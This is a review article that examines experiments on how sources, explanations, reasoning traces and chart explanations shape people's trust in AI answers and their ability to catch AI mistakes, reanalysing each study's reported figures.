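Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers could have spotted those mistakes without opening a source. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

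People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83.3% when it was consistent. This supports the view that explanations help when they are easy to check, since comparing two numbers on the screen takes only a few seconds. It is also some evidence that people read and use explanations, though they still accepted most of the answers that the explanations contradicted.

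Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in ChatGPT's output rather than planting them, so the comparison is between different questions. There were only three such answers, and people may have doubted them more for other reasons.

### When trust does not follow quality

Participants in all these experiments had to judge for themselves whether an answer was well supported. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested what happens when the system provides that information. The study used a retrieval-based system to generate two answers to each of 30 questions. The better answer was based on relevant passages that covered the question well. The weaker one covered only part of the topic, or relied on what the model had learned in training and had no sources.

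Twenty-one crowdworkers made 300 comparisons between these pairs. They first said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. Depending on the question, the explanations listed supporting passages, linked individual statements to passages, or described how much of the topic the answer covered. All the explanations were truthful. In one, for example, participants read that the weaker answer had no traceable origin.

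People trusted the better answer more in 84 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. This large improvement favours the view that explanations inform people. However, the explanations practically identified the weaker answer, and asking people the same question again right after showing them a warning may have encouraged them to change their minds. Six workers made 60% of the comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

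In the other 135 comparisons, people did not favour the better answer even when they could see the explanation. Judging by their comments, some preferred an answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some relied on what they already knew. Several thought sources were unnecessary for subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best. This seems reasonable, so choosing the answer with weaker sources was not always a mistake.

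*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with 160 crowdworkers, found that flawed explanations lowered ratings of an answer's usefulness. Flaws in the answer itself, such as factual errors, did not seem to affect the ratings. An accurate explanation may therefore be most useful when it points out a problem that people would otherwise miss.

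### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Sources or explanations | Questions | Outcome measured | View the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Links, sometimes including one bad one | Policy and public affairs | Trust and willingness to share | Persuasion |
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant or random citations | Participants' own | Trust | Persuasion, weakly |
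| Miroyan and colleagues | Whatever the AI systems cited | Participants' own | Preference between two answers | Persuasion, but only a correlation |
| Warren and colleagues | Icons that nobody could open | Three with known answers | Trust and impressions | None clearly |
| Kim and colleagues | Real, relevant and mostly accurate pages | Hard facts with known answers | Agreement with right and wrong answers | Cheap checking for sources, persuasion for explanations |
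| Łajewska and Balog | Truthful notes on support and coverage | Factual and subjective | Which answer people trusted more | Informing |

The type of question probably matters a good deal. A web page can show that lungs contain more water than skin, but it can't settle whether raising taxes on the rich would increase revenue. On many of Li and Aral's topics, even a careful reader would have found evidence on both sides, and might reasonably have trusted the answer more because it cited some of that evidence.

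Source quality probably matters even more. Kim and colleagues warn that junk or broken links presumably wouldn't help people rely on AI appropriately, and could do harm by making an answer look trustworthy. None of these experiments tested this directly. To test it, researchers would need to give people right and wrong answers with either good or misleading sources, and record which answers they accept.

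In the Theta experiment, the results for sources fit both the view that people benefit from seeing the grounds for an answer and the view that they benefit from an easy way to check it. The results for explanations help distinguish the two. If people mainly needed to see the grounds, explanations should have helped them reject wrong answers, but explanations made them less likely to do so. Sources gave people something outside the chatbot to check its answers against. Opening them wasn't especially easy, though, which may be why most people didn't.

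Sources without an explanation were the best display for catching mistakes, but they would not always lead to the most correct answers. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 74% of questions correctly with both an explanation and sources, 72% with an explanation alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. Explanations raise these scores because people who see them are more likely to accept Theta's answer, which is usually right. Someone who always copied Theta's answer would have scored 90%.

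Sources may also protect real users less than they protected these participants. People in the Theta experiment opened a source for about a quarter of the responses that had them, while Google users in Pew's study opened one on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

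## How visible reasoning changes trust and reliance

In the Theta experiment, short explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. A reasoning trace is usually much longer and may contain doubts, false starts and checks. Readers could use these to judge how reliable an answer is, or they could take the trace's length as a sign of careful work. Four experiments have tested what people do with visible reasoning, but they measured different things: whether people accept answers, whether they notice mistakes in the reasoning, which formats they like, and how well they solve problems.

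### Judging answers to problems that people can't solve

The entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on reliance. It had five groups of about 25 people each. Everyone judged DeepSeek R1's answers to the same four problems, plus four drawn at random from a larger set.

Palod and colleagues report precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because the AI gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

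wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the group that saw the full trace, this is 0.76 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%. The table gives the results for all five groups. (Another table in the paper has acceptance rates that differ from these by about a point.)

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap, in points | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
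| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, but accepted wrong answers just 2 points more often. They also made as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this conclusion about traces, because a trace that only persuaded people should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar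 amounts.

Palod and colleagues also write in the introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with the answer alone. But in their results, false trust was highest with the answer alone (47.3%) and lower with the trace (41.9%). They acknowledge the high figure in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

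The reasoning trace didn't help people reject wrong answers, since people who saw it still accepted more than half of them. Its apparent benefit came from people accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

The benefit of the trace is uncertain. Every significance test compares another group with the two-sided group, so none compares the trace with the answer alone. A rough calculation from the reported counts, treating every judgement as independent, suggests that the trace probably made people accept more right answers, but the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The trace and two-sided groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they accepted right or wrong answers. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that traces inform people, but it gives little reason to think that they only persuade.

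Participants also said that 56.5% of the raw traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One might expect the reverse, because a second model wrote the arguments afterwards, whereas the trace was at least text that the first model had produced on the way to its answer.

People accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they found its reasoning trace helpful, and 36% of the time when they didn't. But their judgements were correct less often when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they didn't (67%). Palod and colleagues take this to mean that people get worse at spotting mistakes as traces become more convincing.

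But the same figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 56% of the problems where people found the trace unhelpful, and about 45% of those where they found it helpful. People seem to have treated a confusing trace as a warning, and that warning may have been slightly useful. With about 200 judgements in the group, the difference could also be due to chance.

People's prior knowledge may matter more than the type of explanation. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 64% of the time with the trace. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged correctly 47% of the time with only the answer and 59% with the trace. Palod and colleagues don't report group sizes or statistical tests for this comparison. If the pattern is real, a trace helps people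 who have little else to judge by and distracts people who could have judged the answer themselves.

### Which mistakes people notice

People can accept or reject an answer without reading the reasoning closely, so Park, Deng and colleagues asked people about the reasoning itself in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Each of 800 online workers saw one moral scenario, presented in a picture and text, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable.

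The researchers had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, write sound reasoning for each scenario. They left some of these chains of reasoning intact and edited the others to contain one type of mistake:

- an omission, which skips an important fact or step;
- a contradiction, in which one part of the reasoning conflicts with another;
- an invented detail, which appears in neither the picture nor the text.

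Two people checked the edited chains and found the intended mistake in about 96% of them. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
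| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People reported an error 15.5% of the time even when the reasoning was sound, so that is the baseline. The rate was 24 percentage points higher when the reasoning had an omission, and more than 50 points higher when it had a contradiction or an invented detail.

In an invented example, an AI reasons about a picture of a woman taking a loaf from a table outside a bakery, beside a sign that says "free". If the AI mentions a security guard, a reader can look at the picture and see that there isn't one. If it calls the woman a customer and later says that she works there, the reader can compare the two sentences. But if it never mentions the sign, nothing in its reasoning looks wrong, and to catch the omission the reader has to notice the sign and realize that it matters.

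This pattern fits the view that explanations help when they make checking easy. People caught most of the mistakes they could find by comparing things on the screen, but missed most of those they had to think of themselves. The pattern also shows that many people do read a chain of reasoning when someone asks them to look for errors. Ordinary users rarely get such a prompt, so they probably notice fewer errors, as the hidden instruction in the study of student dropouts suggests.

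Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six AI models and found that omissions were also the most common error. When they gave models the same error-spotting task as the participants, the models also caught contradictions and invented details much more reliably than omissions. So a second AI that reviews the reasoning may miss the same mistakes as the user.

### Agreement, trust and confident wording

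People who agreed with a verdict tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82). People who reported an error tended to agree less (−0.29) and trust less (−0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that trust mostly reflects whether people like the verdict, and that people who agree with it examine the reasoning less.

The second part of this conclusion doesn't follow from the correlations. Agreement may make people careless, but finding an error is also a good reason to disagree. Participants answered the question about errors first, so their answer may have affected their later ratings. The quality of the reasoning clearly mattered, because contradictions and invented details each lowered trust by about one point on the seven-point scale. Average trust was also below the midpoint in every condition, so it is an overstatement to say that people trusted the flawed reasoning.

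The link between agreement and trust is also less surprising for moral questions than for arithmetic. Someone who thinks an AI has just made a bad moral judgement has an obvious reason not to want it to make similar ones. Since people can reasonably disagree about a moral verdict, this experiment can't show whether reasoning makes people accept wrong answers.

Park and colleagues also changed the wording of the reasoning without changing its content. One version used words like "might" and "possibly", another was neutral, and a third used confident phrases like "it is evident that". Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds that someone would report an error by nearly 40%. For example, if 60% of readers would report an error in a neutral text, about 48% would report it in a confident one. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so a developer who surveyed users only about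 trust would probably miss this effect.

The estimate seems to average over sound and flawed reasoning, so some of the reports that disappeared may have been false alarms. If so, confident wording made people less willing to report errors in general, but not necessarily worse at finding them. In an experiment by Sun and others, cited in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026), how certain an AI's reasons sounded also affected how much people relied on it.

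### The formats people prefer

Developers can also change how they organize the steps. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited through class announcements at their university. The problems involved arithmetic, logic, or combining facts from several passages. GPT-5 solved each problem in all six formats, and the researchers kept only those it answered correctly every time.

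Each participant worked on three problems and saw each one in all six formats. For one problem, the researchers planted a mistake in some versions, and participants had to say which step, if any, was wrong. A false alarm means reporting a mistake in a version that had none.

| Format | Chose it as overall favourite | False alarms | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps in order | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
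| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The format with a plan was the most popular, but people who used it found the planted mistake only 57% of the time. People who used plain steps found it 95.5% of the time and raised the fewest false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to how well a format supports checking.

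This is probably true of the format with a plan, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Thirteen people preferred the plan and 11 preferred the plain steps. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two and five false alarms. The comparison is also uneven because, for the problems that combined facts, the researchers planted mistakes in only two formats, the smaller questions and the template.

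Participants were sometimes right about what helped them. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, the smaller questions got the most votes (13 of 50), and participants found 90.5% of the mistakes in that format.

A visible structure may show how the reasoning is organized without showing which parts matter. Even with the template, the best format for spotting where the reasoning changed direction, more than a third of responses didn't identify any such point. Participants also agreed little about which step led most directly to the answer. None of the formats made clear which step a person should check if they have time for only one.

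### Solving problems beside a trace

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied 559 people who used a chatbot to help them solve problems themselves. Each person worked on ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, with the chatbot beside the problem. They had to send it at least one message per problem but could otherwise use it as they liked. The chatbot's own answers were right on five of the ten problems.

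The researchers assigned each person to one of three groups. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, and another saw a short summary of its reasoning followed by the answer. The third group saw the full reasoning trace, then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers hoped this would encourage people to think for themselves first.

| | Answer only | Full trace, then answer | Summary and answer |
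|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting the chatbot was to use (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

Fernandes and colleagues found that people with the summary solved about as many problems as people with only the answer, while people with the full trace solved fewer. Before collecting any data, the team had predicted that both the trace and the summary would improve scores. Both kinds of reasoning increased trust and made the chatbot more interesting to use.

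The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is the fairest, because both groups used GPT-5, and the closest to ordinary use, because the big commercial products show summaries. Trust was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale with the summary, but performance was no better. This favours the persuasion view, although the total scores don't show whether people accepted more wrong answers, because a summary could have helped on some problems and hurt on others.

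The group that saw the full trace may have scored lower for several reasons. It used gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model than GPT-5, because the researchers needed a model that reveals its raw trace. They chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have answered less well. This group was also the only one that had to press a button for the answer. The result therefore can't show that long traces make people perform worse.

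The scores are consistent with the full-trace group copying the AI more. Someone who always copied its answer would have scored 5, and this group came closest to that. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 35% of the full-trace group described mostly taking its answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. One participant wrote of having "just followed exactly what it suggested". The difference is small, though, and the researchers had to classify people from brief written comments.

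Other participants used the reasoning more carefully. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out their own answer and then compared it with the AI's. One person in the summary group said they kept their own answer unless the AI's reasoning persuaded them. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace too long or confusing, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

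All three groups greatly overestimated how many problems they had solved. The overestimate was largest with the full trace (2.4 problems, against 1.7 with only the answer) because people who saw the trace solved fewer problems but gave almost the same estimates as those who saw only the answer.

Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who enjoyed the chatbot more tended to overestimate themselves more, even after accounting for their trust in it. The researchers suggest that people mistake a smooth, interesting conversation for evidence of their own success. This is plausible, but participants rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have rated it higher.

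Participants made more correct judgements with Palod's trace than with the answer alone, but they solved fewer problems with the trace in the LSAT experiment. Their ability to solve the problems unaided may partly explain the difference. Palod's participants could rarely do so. In the LSAT experiment, all three groups beat the AI's score of 5, so many people must have been able to correct its mistakes. For them, following the AI's reasoning could mean abandoning better reasoning of their own. The difference in Palod's experiment between people who knew the answer and people who didn't also fits this explanation, but no experiment has varied both people's ability and the display.

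### Thinking as a sign of warmth and competence

Visible "thinking" can also affect how people see a chatbot even when the thinking contains no reasoning about the problem. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), participants told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them. Some of them saw a thinking panel for five seconds before the chatbot gave its advice.

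For one group, the panel described an aim to be supportive and validate the person's feelings. For another, it described an aim to give expert, evidence-based guidance. A third group saw no thinking. The researchers generated the advice for all three groups the same way.

People found the chatbot warm, empathic and caring when they saw the supportive thoughts, and trustworthy and competent when they saw the thoughts about expertise. They described the version without visible thinking as less warm and less engaging, and felt it had made little effort. The thoughts about expertise made the chatbot seem more competent but gave people no evidence that its advice was better. These results are about impressions and don't show whether anyone followed the advice.

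Even very short thoughts can have this effect. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmidmaier and others in which a mental-health chatbot seemed more empathic when it displayed brief reactions, such as "That makes me sad", before its reply. People may treat visible thinking as a sign of effort, as one person in Warren and colleagues' interviews did with links. If so, part of the extra trust in the LSAT experiment may have come from simply having a summary, regardless of its content. Researchers could test this by comparing a real summary with one that has no useful information.

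### Length, order and arguments on both sides

None of these experiments varied the length of the reasoning alone. Long traces are harder to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's traces harder to understand and more mentally demanding than the other formats tested, which included summaries and after-the-fact explanations. But participants in the LSAT experiment reported about the same workload whether they saw the full trace, a summary or only the answer, perhaps because they could skip what they didn't want to read.

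A summary is easier to read than the full reasoning trace, but it isn't necessarily more useful for judging the answer. In one of Palod's examples, R1's trace for an integral states a mathematical rule, checks whether it always holds by deriving it again, and then applies it. The summary only states and applies the rule, which saves the reader a lot of time but removes the evidence that the model checked it. A summary could also hide real confusion in the trace, which might explain why Palod's participants did slightly better with the full trace than with the summary (60.4% against 56.2%).

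That difference is small, however, and nobody tested whether it was significant. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, the summary group solved more problems, but the two displays used different models. So it is still unclear whether full traces or summaries lead to better decisions.

Evidence on whether reasoning should come before or after the answer is just as limited. Palod and colleagues put the trace and the summary above the AI's answer but the one-sided and two-sided arguments below it, so position could explain some of the differences between these displays. In the LSAT experiment, the full-trace group scored lowest even though the answer was hidden behind a button, but the button might still help with a better model or a shorter text. To test the effect of order, researchers would need to show some people the reasoning before the answer and others the same reasoning after the same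 answer.

The evidence for two-sided arguments is somewhat better. Palod and colleagues produced them by giving DeepSeek V3 the problem and R1's answer, and asking for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not. They didn't tell V3 whether the answer was right. For the integral, which R1 got right, V3's argument against the answer mostly lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that R1 made any. A careful reader might conclude from such weak objections that the answer is probably right.

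People accepted 47% of wrong answers when they saw the case for and against the answer, and 58% when they saw only the case for it, a significant difference in the main analysis. Those who saw both sides also accepted fewer right answers (68% versus 75%), but this difference wasn't significant. They made significantly more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer. In a simpler analysis in the paper's appendix, however, neither of the two significant differences remained significant. The two-sided text could also be twice as long as the one-sided text, so the groups differed in how much they had to read as well as in whether they saw objections.

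If the results hold up, a two-sided argument would suit tasks where a wrong answer could injure someone, because people who saw one accepted fewer wrong answers. People who saw a trace accepted more right answers, so a trace would suit tasks where the AI is usually right and its mistakes do little harm.

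## Whether people understand what an explanation shows

People can read an explanation and feel that they understand the AI without having learned anything about it. The one-sided arguments in Palod's experiment often gave people this feeling, even though a different model had written them.

Questionnaires measure only whether people feel they understand an explanation, which researchers call perceived understanding. To find out whether people can use what an explanation shows them, researchers have to test them.

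### Four tests

Suppose a bank's AI approves or refuses loans and displays a chart of the features that mattered most. A researcher could test a loan officer's understanding of it in at least four ways:

| Test | What the researcher asks | How someone could pass without understanding the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next output | Will the AI approve this new applicant? | Assume that the AI would decide as they would |
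| Say what would change it | What would have got this refused applicant approved? | Name the longest bar on the chart |
| Spot its mistakes | Which of these decisions is wrong? | Judge the applications without the AI |
| Summarize its strategy | How does the AI generally decide? | Repeat the labels on the chart |

The same person can do well on one test and badly on another, so a study that uses only one may be misleading. Predicting outputs is also an odd task for people who would normally just see them.

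### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they know how everyday things work until they have to explain them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

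Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand the way things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence alone doesn't explain the illusion.

*Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, Chromik's (2021) doctoral dissertation, includes two experiments that he and four colleagues ran to test whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. They explored a table of loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of how likely the borrower was to default. Coloured shading, calculated with a popular method called SHAP, showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction.

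Participants rated their understanding after each stage. A rating of 1 meant knowing which features the AI used, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant understanding the exact effect of each value and how the features interacted.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
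| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked people to predict the AI's estimate of a borrower's risk to within a range of about 20 percentage points, and two asked which of three borrowers it would rate highest or lowest. Participants with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and those online got 2.66, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

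People rated their own understanding and were also tested on it, and they did much worse on the test than one might expect from their ratings. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation. Explanations raised this rating by 0.42 points, but it fell below 4.33 after participants saw their results.

Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the group with a moderator. Its members spent about 11 minutes on the explanation, compared with under 7 minutes for the online group. Chromik and his colleagues conclude that explaining something to yourself exposes gaps only if you are willing to put in the effort. That seems plausible, but one group was also recruited from a university mailing list and the other from a crowdworking site.

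The drop in ratings after the test results is weaker evidence of an illusion. Someone could understand the relative importance of the features, and so deserve a 4, but still be unable to predict the AI's estimates to within 20 points. They might lower their rating simply because the test was harder than they expected. The drop after writing is more convincing because nobody had yet told participants that they were wrong.

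The experiments also don't show whether the explanations improved people's actual understanding, because every participant saw explanations before taking the test. Participants who described their thinking aloud had noticed some real patterns, but they struggled to generalize from explanations of single cases. Some remembered a rule involving a few features, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered.

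*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow as AI becomes easier to consult, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up. The loan experiments can't test this because their participants studied a table and had no access to a chatbot.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help people decide when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula that a computer had fitted to past sales.

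Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. Some people could also see the formula, including how much each feature added to the price, and others could not. The formula used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model without seeing its formula. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

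The last apartment was deliberately strange, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula could in principle have worked out why, but they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

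Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people focused so much on the formula that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that it was unusual, and for those participants the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People also corrected the model's mistakes better in the third experiment, where they had estimated every price before they knew there would be a model.

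The clearest result depends on a single apartment, which had no true price because the researchers invented it. With a real apartment that had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups in the first two experiments did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. Still, the studies tested understanding directly, and they are strong evidence that people can learn how a model works without getting better at using it. This casts doubt on the view that explanations help by revealing bad grounds, because the bad grounds were already on the screen, and people were helped instead by a note that made the problem easy to see.

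### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, they watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use software that charts what influences a model's predictions. The model used American census data from 1994 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The charts then showed a spike at 38, as if people of that age were more likely to be high earners. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense.

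On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion. This average may overstate what participants learned from the charts, because ten people recognized that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today, which they could have said without looking at a chart. Four of the problems were faults in data preparation, and participants noticed those only 11 times out of a possible 44.

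They nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The two figures measure slightly different things, since someone could read the spike correctly and not wonder what caused it. But Kaur and colleagues found that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the software because it was popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

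In a follow-up survey, the researchers recruited 197 people with experience of machine learning and showed about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, so they hadn't completely ignored the charts. But they rated the explanations about as reasonable, and the model about as ready for use, as people who saw the correct charts did. One person who saw a mislabeled chart explained that being married, white and college-educated indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

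Self-ratings can still help show which of two displays is clearer, even if people overestimate how well they understand either one. The survey compared SHAP with software that directly charts how a simpler kind of model works. People who used that software read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and were more confident that they understood them.

### Readable reasoning

Studies of reasoning traces have mostly relied on self-ratings. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, people found DeepSeek R1's traces the hardest to follow. The researchers also used those traces to train four smaller models, and compared the traces with summaries of them, after-the-fact explanations, and program-generated steps that were correct by construction.

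R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four. The program's steps were among the worst for training, but people found them the easiest to follow. The table gives two of the ratings, from separate groups of 25 people:

| Text | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 |
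| Program's correct steps | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Text that helps to train a model evidently need not be easy for people to read, which is a reason to doubt that raw traces will work as explanations without editing. But the participants didn't have to predict anything or find a mistake, so the study can't show which text they understood best. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the most popular format was one of the worst for finding a planted error.

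In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested understanding with 18 participants. Each person saw three of R1's reasoning traces, one as raw text and two as interactive diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sorted the steps into phases, such as finding a first solution and checking it, and summarized each phase. One diagram showed the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline. People could click on a phase to read the original text.

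Participants summarized the AI's strategy, and two researchers graded the summaries from 0 to 2 without knowing which display each person had used. The median grade was 1.5 with both the block diagram and the timeline, and 1 with the raw text. Participants also had to find the step at which the AI became confident of its answer. Thirteen people found it with the block diagram, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline.

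Felder and colleagues conclude that both diagrams helped people understand the reasoning more accurately, but their evidence is rather thin. In the tests of understanding, the only significant improvement was in estimating how much of the trace the AI had spent checking its work. The typical error was 0.3 percentage points with the blocks and 14.6 with the raw text, but the diagrams displayed the answer, so people only had to read it off.

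The diagrams may still be worth having. People found the blocks less demanding than the raw text, which one person compared to "a book without chapters", and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the diagrams. Several were surprised at how long the AI had spent rechecking itself, which they might otherwise have missed. But the diagrams didn't help them judge the AI's answers. They judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, so there was almost no room to improve.

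### Written text beside a chart

Developers can also ask a language model to explain another system's charts. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kinds data scientists use, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Participants saw each chart once by itself and once with GPT-5.6 Sol's written explanation of how to read it and what it meant.

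Average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 when the text was present. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results. Participants rated their own understanding and trust, and none took a test.

People whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to show a larger increase in trust. In a statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts, or it may have sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding. They recommend that developers of high-stakes systems also use comprehension checks and test whether people can find errors.

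The texts also did more than explain the charts, because the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards reported that heat maps had helped inspectors raise their detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That improvement is a good reason to trust the system, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone read the heat map. Of the seven charts, the circuit-board chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding.

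Participants spent only about 5% longer on a page when it had the text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or many of them may have only skimmed the text. A few test questions about each chart would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

The format of an explanation may affect how people rate their own understanding and trust, even when the content is the same. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) studied how members of the public and medical students responded to explanations of a tool for assessing cancer risk. Their ratings of comprehension and trust seemed to depend more on whether the explanation was in text than on which method produced its content.

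### What expertise adds

Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject can each be useful. The doctors who questioned the link between asthma and a lower risk of death from pneumonia needed medical knowledge. The data scientists needed to know how filling in missing values can distort a chart. Most of them presumably did know, but didn't think of it when they saw the spike. Most people likewise know that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms, and a short note was enough to make them use that knowledge.

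Experience may make people more suspicious as well as more knowledgeable. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to accept the sabotaged charts. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists. They found that curiosity drove novices to use such tools, while efficiency and caution drove experts' use.

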